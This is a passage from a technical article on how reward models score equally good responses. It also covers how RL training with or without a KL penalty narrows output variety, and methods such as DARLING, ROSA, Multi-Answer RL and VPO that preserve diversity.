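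Exact ties seem rare overall in results on the benchmark from Malik and colleagues. A Stanford database of these results covers 188 models, and about 2% of its entries have the fractional scores that ties produce. This doesn't contradict the finding about judges, since reward models that output finely graded scores will almost never produce an exact tie.

On Ties prompts, a coarse scale can be an advantage. If a judge rates all seven rainbow colours 10 and brown 9, the spread is 0 and the gap is 1, so it passes both checks. The result is fragile, though, because if the judge rates indigo 9, indigo ties with brown and the judge fails both checks. Equal ratings help here only if the judge reserves them for equally good answers.

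### Why Ties scores predicted little about later use

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in practice. They took prompts from seven existing tests, with tasks including mathematics, code, factual questions and following instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and they used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. Reward models with higher average scores on RewardBench 2 tended to pick better responses (correlation 0.87). The correlation was lower for Ties and for Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic.

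Their explanation is that Ties and Focus measure skills that the seven tests don't directly capture, so the weak correlation doesn't make those skills unimportant. This is plausible, and for Ties there is a more specific reason to expect a weak correlation. Picking the best of 16 responses depends only on which one scores highest. If "red" and "indigo" are both correct, a reward model that always picks "red" isn't penalised, however much higher it scores "red" than "indigo". This experiment could therefore hardly have detected what the margin check measures.

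The spread should matter more in reinforcement learning, where every score affects the policy. Malik and colleagues give this as the reason for the margin check, because training should favour correct answers over incorrect ones more strongly than it favours some correct answers over others. They trained policies with 17 of the reward models using PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, they evaluated the policies with ordinary ability tests, which don't show whether a policy still gives a variety of correct answers.

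Those runs also showed that a benchmark score can be a poor predictor of the result of training. The policy, built on Tulu 3, averaged 54.1 before training. A reward model built on a different starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged 72.9 on RewardBench 2 but raised the policy's average to only 54.5. A reward model built on the same starting model as the policy averaged 49.8 on RewardBench 2 and raised the policy's average to 60.2. A developer choosing a reward model for its Ties score would still have to check that it suits the policy.

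### Open-ended responses of similar quality

The rainbow prompt has a short, undisputed list of correct answers. Poems are harder to test because someone first has to establish that two of them are equally good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) approached this in *Artificial Hivemind* by collecting many more ratings than usual.

The researchers started with 37,426 short prompts people had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to identify those with more than one valid response. This gave 26,070 open-ended prompts, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and 8,817 with a single valid response. The paper mainly examines how similarly different models respond to open-ended prompts, but it also tests how well models judge the responses.

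For each of 50 prompts, the researchers had 25 people rate each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, which produced 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of responses per prompt, which produced 12,500 comparisons. They then measured how closely the ratings and comparisons agreed with scores from six leading reward models, four judges, and 56 language models whose scores reflected the probability they assigned to each response.

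To find responses of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues removed those with unusually high or low ratings. They also kept the 60% to 95% of pairs that the most people had called similar. They report that the correlation between models' scores and people's average ratings fell significantly on both kinds of subset, and that it also fell on responses that divided the raters. They conclude that reward models give diverging scores to equally good responses.

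Some of this fall is bound to be statistical. If the responses become closer in quality while the reward model's errors stay the same size, the errors account for a larger share of the variation in its scores and the correlation drops.

A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If r is the correlation across all responses, and u is the standard deviation of quality in the subset divided by that in the full set, the expected correlation in the subset is

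r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The strictest filter in *Artificial Hivemind* removes ratings more than half an interquartile range beyond the middle half of the data. If average ratings followed a normal distribution, this would keep about 82% of the responses and reduce the standard deviation to 0.69 of its original value. A correlation of 0.50 between the reward model's scores and the average ratings would then fall to 0.37, even though the model judged the remaining responses no worse than before. This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship and errors of constant size, so real data would differ somewhat.

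Errors in the human averages lower the correlation further. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. This error hardly matters when responses range from terrible to excellent. But if their true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2, half the variance in the average ratings is noise, and even a perfect reward model would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with them.

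The same problem affects the responses that divided raters. Raters who disagree as much as possible on a 1-to-5 scale spread their ratings evenly, for an average of 3, so the most divisive responses will tend to have similar averages. The smallest of these subsets, the top 2% of 750 responses, contained 15, which is very few for estimating a correlation.

For pairs, the measure of disagreement has another weakness. It is

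1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes

This measure gives 0.5, its highest possible value, both when all 25 raters call a pair a tie and when half the raters prefer each response. The "high disagreement" pairs can therefore include some whose two responses every rater considered equally good.

Jiang and colleagues got similar results with other ways of choosing the subsets, but any method that selects similar responses narrows the range. A better check would be to compare the observed fall with the one the formula predicts. A much larger observed fall would probably mean that reward models are worse at judging similar responses, as the researchers hypothesised.

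Even then, correlation wouldn't measure whether a reward model scores equally good responses equally. Suppose people give four poems average ratings of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. A reward model that scores them 3.03, 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00 has a correlation of −1 with those ratings, even though its scores are nearly equal. Another that scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a perfect correlation, but its scores are far apart. If the small differences in the ratings are noise, the first reward model is better. The 25 ratings per response would allow a fairer test. Like the Ties test, it would compare the spread of a reward model's scores among well-rated responses with the gap between those scores and the scores of poorly rated responses.

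### When the prompt states a preference

A reward model could pass the Ties test by scoring answers only on whether they are correct. That works for "Name a colour of the rainbow", but it fails when the user asks for a particular kind of response, as in "Write something short about rain that doesn't rhyme."

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether reward models notice such preferences. They built 1,097 test items, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, in three steps:

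1. Language models wrote four responses to a general prompt in clearly different styles. The styles varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
2. Another model read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each one, designed to make that response the best choice.
3. Models reworded each new prompt twice, which gave 12 prompts per item.

In one item, the responses all explain "armed robbery". One prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one. The researchers checked that the responses in the mathematics and code items were correct, so these should differ only in style.

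A reward model that ignored the stated preference would rank the four responses in the same order every time. Each response is the best for one of the four prompts, so the model would pick the better response in 50% of pairs and the best of four in 25% of cases. Among the 24 model set-ups that Zhou and Li tested, the highest scores were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on choosing among four.

The second figure isn't surprisingly low given the first, though Zhou and Li interpret it as evidence that choosing among several responses is especially hard. Picking the best of four means getting three comparisons right, and a reward model that got each one right independently 70% of the time would get all three right only 34% of the time.

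They also measured how often a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. A high figure is good only if the rankings are also accurate, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would score 100%.

| Model and method | Better of two (%) | Best of four (%) | Same ranking for all wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reward model | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
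| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each separately | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each separately | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

Qwen3-235B was about as accurate as the 8B reward model when it ranked the responses together, but its rankings changed far more with the wording. Judges did worse when they rated responses separately, probably because of ties, since a response has to score strictly higher to count as preferred. Qwen2.5-7B got only 43.8% of pairs right this way, which is worse than ignoring the preference and is easiest to explain if it often gave both responses the same rating.

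Four of the reward models appear in both Zhou and Li's results and those of Malik and colleagues.

| Reward model | Ties score | Better of two on RMGAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 76.5 | 67.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 | 64.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 70.0 |

Of the four models, the one with the lowest Ties score did best on RMGAP. Four models are too few to establish a relationship between the scores, but a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

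RMGAP's prompts and responses all come from language models, and people inspected only a random 20% of the items. Some errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about which style suits a prompt. Zhou and Li also didn't test whether reward models that do well on RMGAP train better policies.

The same material could test both abilities together. A researcher could score the four responses against the original, general prompt and then against each specific one. The scores should be close together for the general prompt and further apart once the prompt states a preference. People would need to confirm that the four responses are equally good for the general prompt, because the styles include "fragmented" and "highly subjective", and a fragmented explanation of armed robbery may be worse for almost everyone.

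## What training does to the model when several responses earn the same reward

If a good haiku and a good limerick earn the same reward, how often the trained policy writes each one depends on the rest of the training set-up, especially on whether it includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### What the penalty preserves

Let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving response y, ref(y) the starting model's probability and R(y) the reward. Training with the penalty maximises

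Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y))

where the probabilities have to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy:

1. Add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Differentiate with respect to π(y) and set the result to zero: R(y) − β(log(π(y)/ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
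3. Solve for π(y). The answer is π(y) = ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls this the "reward-tilted reference". Z cancels when we compare two responses, a and b:

π(a)/π(b) = ref(a)/ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

If two responses earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and they keep their starting proportions. Suppose the starting model answers the rain prompt with a good haiku 60% of the time, a good limerick 20% of the time and prose 20% of the time. The poems earn 1 and the prose earns 0. With β at 0.25, the best policy writes haikus about 75% of the time, limericks about 25% and prose less than 0.5%, so there are still three haikus for every limerick. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β approaches 0, the optimum approaches the starting model with its invalid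 responses filtered out.

The penalty therefore preserves only the variety the starting model already has. If that model almost never writes limericks, the best penalised policy won't write many either, however small β is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why penalised training can produce a narrow policy. The other is that rewards are rarely exactly equal.

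### How a small gap in reward becomes a large one in behaviour

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a haiku or a limerick, and the limerick earns 0.2 more reward. With β at 0.05, the best policy favours the limerick by odds of exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or 54.6 to 1, so it writes limericks 98.2% of the time.

| β | Share of limericks with a reward gap of 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 |
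| 0.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.1 | 88.1 |
| 0.05 | 98.2 |
| 0.001 | more than 99.9 |

When 55 of 100 raters choose the limerick, Bradley–Terry training learns a reward gap of 0.2. With β at 1, the policy would reproduce the raters' 55–45 split. With β at 0.05, the policy raises the raters' odds to the twentieth power, so it almost always produces the response they only slightly preferred. GX-Chen and colleagues mention 0.001 as an example of a low β, and at that setting a gap of 0.004 has the same effect. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove more generally that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration if the best response's lead is large enough relative to β.

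GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix based on the formula. Their method, MARA, raises the reward of good responses that the starting model rarely gives, so that all the good responses become about equally likely at the optimum. If the starting model writes three haikus for every limerick and β is 0.05, the limerick needs a bonus of only 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

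All of this describes the best possible policy, which a real model may be unable to represent. Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses, three of them valid. One policy almost matches the filtered proportions but gives an invalid response 7% of the time. Another gives one of the valid responses 88% of the time and an invalid one only 2% of the time. With these numbers, the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064, although it rarely gives the other two valid responses. Lowering β to get more correct answers can therefore reduce variety even when all valid responses earn the same reward.

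### Why training without the penalty also narrows the policy

Some developers leave the penalty out. If every acceptable response then earns 1, a policy that always writes haikus gets the same reward as one that writes haikus half the time. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains why training still tends to produce a policy close to the first kind.

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to the rain prompt: ten good haikus, four good limericks and two paragraphs of prose. The average reward is 0.875, so each poem's reward is 0.125 above average and GRPO reinforces each poem equally. Haikus get two and a half times as much reinforcement in total because there are more of them, so the next batch will probably contain even more haikus. Once the probability of a limerick has fallen to 1%, a batch of 16 has only a 15% chance of containing one, so most batches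 can't reinforce limericks at all.

Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. The output that started with the highest probability came to dominate. When all three started with equal probabilities, chance differences in the first samples determined which one dominated.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing happens without any sampling noise. In their simplified model, the log of the ratio between two responses' probabilities changes at the rate

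p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is a response's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. If the advantages are equal, the more probable response pulls further ahead.

The advantage of a correct response shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes more accurate, so collapse slows down. A policy could therefore still be fairly varied when its developer stops training, even though Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable.

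### How much narrowing researchers have measured

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench to measure this. Its problems have several correct solutions, and a program both checks a solution and identifies which one it is. In one task, the model has to colour the points of a graph so that the colouring satisfies certain rules. The main measure is the chance that two correct responses to the same problem give different solutions.

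In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on five kinds of task with each of three reinforcement-learning methods. Its correct responses became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, it could solve 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training, the lowest count among the three methods was 22.

Much stronger models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each and got all 1,024 responses right, but it averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Even with 512 responses per problem, it found less than 2% of the known solutions to the Python tasks. These results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition, since d'Aliberti and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 Sol before that training.

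### When settling on one answer matters

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2026; first released in 2025) sorts prompts into eight categories by what could usefully differ between responses.

| Category | Example | What could usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | "Name one Spanish-speaking country." | The answer |
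| Random choice | "Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice." | The result |
| Problem with a checkable solution | "How many divisors does 196 have?" | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Designing a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Factual inquiry | "Why is Isaac Newton famous?" | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | "Tell me a riddle." | The creative elements, such as plot or tone |
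| Advice or opinion | "What is a good Mother's day gift?" | The view |

The categories matter because a general measure of variety can reward the wrong kind of difference. If a prompt asks how many divisors 196 has, a second way of counting them may be an improvement, but such a measure can also reward an incorrect answer just for being different.

In a small study, 22 people judged whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Judgments by language models that were told what should differ in each category correlated strongly with the majority's (0.90 to 0.94). A standard measure of similarity in meaning did less well (0.78). The participants did not judge whether they wanted the responses to differ, so the study supports the definitions in the table more than the claim that variety is desirable in any particular category.

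Someone who asks only once for a Spanish-speaking country isn't affected if the policy says "Peru" every time. In a discussion of the Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one contributor says that settling on the single best action is arguably what you want from a decision-maker, but not from a model of a distribution over texts.

Repetition is a bigger problem when someone uses several responses. A writer looking for ideas, for example, gets almost no value from near-copies. With the policy that writes limericks 98.2% of the time, if a user presses "regenerate" because they didn't like the first poem, the chance that the two poems have different forms is only about 3.5%. Asking for "something different" in the same conversation works better because the model can see what it has already written.

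Search over many samples has a similar problem. Suppose a programming problem can be approached in two ways, but only one works, and the policy uses that one 1.8% of the time. Sixteen attempts have a 25% chance of including the working approach. If the policy used both approaches equally often, sixteen attempts would almost certainly include it.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a related cost by removing an option that a solution relied on, such as an ingredient from a meal-planning task. Models trained to keep several solutions were more likely to have one that still worked.

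Giving many users the same response can also make it less useful in a way that no single user can see. If 1,000 people ask for a name for a new café and 980 get the same one, each of them may like it, but it is much less useful to all of them because they share it.

Losing alternatives might even reduce accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li found that accuracy could drop abruptly late in training, in two model families and with five training methods, two of which included a penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of distinct strategies. Their remedy gives the policy prompts that suggest different strategies and stops any one strategy from dominating. It improved results by up to 13.4 percentage points, which fits their explanation, but the suggested strategies could also have helped in other ways.

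### A varied policy or a varied response

Variety can mean that a policy gives one user a haiku and another a limerick, or that a single response includes both. Training for one kind of variety doesn't necessarily produce the other, and users may want only one of them.

For example, suppose again that 70% of users who ask the Georgia question mean the country. A policy that always answers "Tbilisi" satisfies 70% of users, while one that answers "Tbilisi" 70% of the time and "Atlanta" 30% of the time satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because it often names the capital of the Georgia the user didn't mean. A response with both capitals answers every user's question. Varying the answer between users does no harm only when each user would accept any of the answers, as with the rainbow prompt.

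By contrast, a user who asks for one suggestion doesn't want a list. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give an example in which a user asks for the name of one shop that sells leather wallets, with no explanation. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" in all four samples. After training with their method, DARLING, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach.com and Bellroy again. This variety suits the request because each user would still get one suggestion.

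### Rewarding variety across separate samples

DARLING calculates its reward in four steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, eight in the main experiments.
2. A reward model scores the quality of each one.
3. A classifier, trained on human labels, decides which responses mean the same thing. A response's distinctness is the share of the other responses that it differs from.
4. The reward is quality multiplied by distinctness.

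Suppose four responses all have quality 1. Three are haikus that the classifier treats as equivalent, and one is a limerick. Each haiku earns 0.33 because it differs from only one of the other three responses, while the limerick earns 1 because it differs from all three. The average reward is 0.5, so training favours limericks. If limericks became more common than haikus, training would favour haikus.

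The table compares DARLING with ordinary GRPO. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness that corrects for length, and the number of distinct responses comes from NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Model and training | Win rate (%) | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |
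| Llama 3.3 70B, before this training | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GRPO | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, DARLING | 80.4 | 4.26 |

With the smaller model, GRPO improved quality but removed more than half of the variety. DARLING kept the variety and improved quality further, which is strong evidence that training can improve quality without reducing variety.

The wallet example suggests that training with DARLING may make responses longer. The user asked for no explanation, but the trained model added a long product pitch to each suggestion. The example includes no reply from a model trained with GRPO, so the quality reward, rather than the variety reward, may be responsible. DARLING also needs a classifier that suits the task, and comparing eight responses in pairs takes up to 28 judgements per prompt.

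Multiplying the two scores can also favour a worse response. In the example above, a mediocre limerick of quality 0.4 would earn 0.4, more than the 0.33 for each good haiku. The paper that introduces the next method makes this criticism of variety bonuses in general.

### Treating each valid answer as a possible reward function

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a developer often doesn't know exactly what a user wants. Its method, ROSA, replaces the single reward with several possible reward functions. For the rain prompt, one function could give 1 to a good haiku and 0 to anything else, and another could do the same for a good limerick.

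The policy writes at least two separate responses. ROSA finds the best score among them under each reward function, then averages these best scores. If the policy writes two good haikus, the best scores are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If it writes one good response in each form, both best scores are 1, so the average is 1. A policy that always writes good haikus therefore averages 0.5, while one that chooses each form half the time averages 0.75, because half of its pairs contain both forms.

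ROSA credits each response only for what it adds to the best scores. If both responses are haikus, neither gets credit, because the other would have earned the same score alone. If one is a haiku and the other a good limerick, both get credit. A bad limerick gets none, so ROSA does not reward poor responses just for being different.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if each reward function accepts one distinct answer and all the functions are equally likely, the best policy gives every valid answer equally often. This holds for two or more samples. The KL penalty, by comparison, keeps the starting model's proportions.

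If the reward functions aren't equally likely, the proportions change. With two samples and weights of 70% and 30%, the formula gives a policy that chooses the answers 70% and 30% of the time. On the Georgia question, that policy satisfies only 58% of users when it gives each of them a single answer. ROSA's score counts only the best of several samples, so it suits search, or prompts where any valid answer will do.

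One experiment tested ROSA on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each rewarding correct answers in a different length range. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems as ordinary training. Another experiment used eight judges, each with a target answer for a problem, but only six, three or one of the targets were correct. ROSA handled the incorrect targets better than ordinary training did.

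The main drawback is that someone has to specify the reward functions. That is easy for seven colours or two forms of poem, but much harder for "Write a poem about rain". Every reward function also has to score every response, so with eight judges each response needs eight scores.

### Practising solutions the policy has already found

d'Aliberti and colleagues use a different remedy, which leaves the reward alone. When the policy first finds a new correct solution to a training problem, the system stores one copy. It then keeps training the policy on all the stored solutions with equal weight, so a solution found once gets as much practice as one found 100 times.

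On five tasks, a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained this way solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than one trained with a version of GRPO, and effectively used 1.9 times as many solutions. The method needs no extra samples, but it adds a training update on up to 16 stored solutions for each prompt. It also can't preserve a solution that the policy never found.

They compared this with strengthening the KL penalty. Averaged over three tasks, the penalty could preserve as much variety only with some loss of correctness. It did better on the Python and meal-planning tasks, where the starting model's responses were already varied. The formula for the penalised optimum suggests this result, since the penalty can only preserve variety that the starting model already has.

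### Rewarding several answers within one response

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Answer RL, which trains a policy to reason once and then give a fixed number of different answers, usually three. The reward is the number of answers in the valid set, and a separate check enforces that they are all different. Unlike in A²Search, the policy doesn't choose how many answers to give, so the reward needs no penalty for adding one. The drawback is that the policy would give the same number of answers to a question with only one valid answer.

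The researchers compared three approaches on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), questions missing some of the necessary information (HotPotQA) and short programming tasks (MBPP). Coverage is their measure of how many correct answers a set contains, and its scale differs between tests. Length is in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes.

| Test | Approach | Coverage | Total length | First answer correct (%) |
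|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single-answer training, sampled three times | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50 |
| DDXPlus | Single-answer training, asked for three answers | 0.67 | 695 | 42 |
| DDXPlus | Multi-Answer RL | 0.79 | 677 | 42 |
| HotPotQA | Single-answer training, sampled three times | 0.17 | 1,466 | 19 |
| HotPotQA | Single-answer training, asked for three answers | 0.23 | 551 | 17 |
| HotPotQA | Multi-Answer RL | 0.27 | 544 | 19 |
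| MBPP | Single-answer training, sampled three times | 0.98 | 512 | 29 |
| MBPP | Single-answer training, asked for three answers | 0.95 | 695 | 35 |
| MBPP | Multi-Answer RL | 1.35 | 235 | 49 |

(For single-answer training sampled three times, the last column is the accuracy of one sample picked at random.)

Multi-Answer RL had the best coverage on all three tests. On the diagnosis test, it also gave about eight different diagnoses in 30 answers, compared with four.

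On that test, first-answer accuracy fell from 50% to 42%. But the model trained to give single answers also scored 42% when asked for three, so the drop seems to come from the format rather than the training. Most of the reduction in length on the two question-answering tests also came from the format, while on the programming test it came from the training. Another drawback, which Puri and colleagues note, is that a model has to write the answers one after another, whereas separate samples can run at the same time.

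A list of answers is more useful if it shows which one is most likely. In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and the reward subtracts the average squared error of these confidences. On the diagnosis test, this cut the typical gap between the model's confidence in its first answer and the accuracy of that answer from 16 percentage points to 1. This version worked less well on HotPotQA, where the three confidences tended to add up to 100% even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

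### Answers that are best under different weightings

Counting correct answers doesn't help much when answers are partly good in different ways. *Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate score for each criterion instead of adding the scores up with fixed weights. As in Multi-Answer RL, the policy gives three answers in one response. VPO then draws many random sets of weights for the criteria, finds the highest-scoring answer under each set and averages those scores.

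Suppose there are two criteria for a poem, vividness and humour. A haiku scores 1 for vividness and 0 for humour, a limerick scores 0 and 1, and a compromise poem scores 0.6 on both. Under a fixed, equal weighting, the compromise gets 0.6 and the other two get 0.5, so ordinary training would favour the compromise.

Under VPO, three copies of the compromise still earn 0.6, because the compromise scores 0.6 under every weighting. A response with all three poems earns 0.76, since the haiku is best when vividness has most of the weight and the limerick is best when humour does.

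Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested VPO on four tasks: questions that need several documents (MuSiQue), mazes, chains of linked facts (EUREQA) and using software tools (ToolRL). They gave each model 30 attempts per problem and recorded the best score under the fixed weights that GRPO had trained on. Max@k is a simpler method that trains the model to maximize the best score among separate samples.

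| Task | Untrained model | GRPO | Max@k | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| EUREQA | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on every task, even though GRPO had trained on the same weights used in the test. VPO's lead over Max@k was smaller, and Max@k did slightly better on ToolRL. With only three attempts, Max@k beat VPO on three of the four tasks.

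On the mazes, the untrained model scored lower than the model trained with GRPO when each had three attempts (0.341 against 0.432), but it beat every trained model with 30 attempts. The GRPO model's score didn't improve between three attempts and 30, which suggests it was repeating the same routes.

VPO trades some first-attempt accuracy for better results over many attempts. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, GRPO solved more problems on the first attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Each VPO response also contains three answers to generate and score, which makes it hard to compare the methods at equal compute. Even with three times as many training responses, GRPO scored 0.763 on MuSiQue with three attempts, below VPO's 0.779.

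VPO doesn't help if the criteria nearly always agree about which answer is best. On UltraFeedback, where five quality scores rose and fell together, it did no better than training on a single score, and sometimes did worse. VPO is also meant for systems in which a program picks the best answer. Without one, a user who asked for "a haiku or a limerick" would have to read three poems and choose one.
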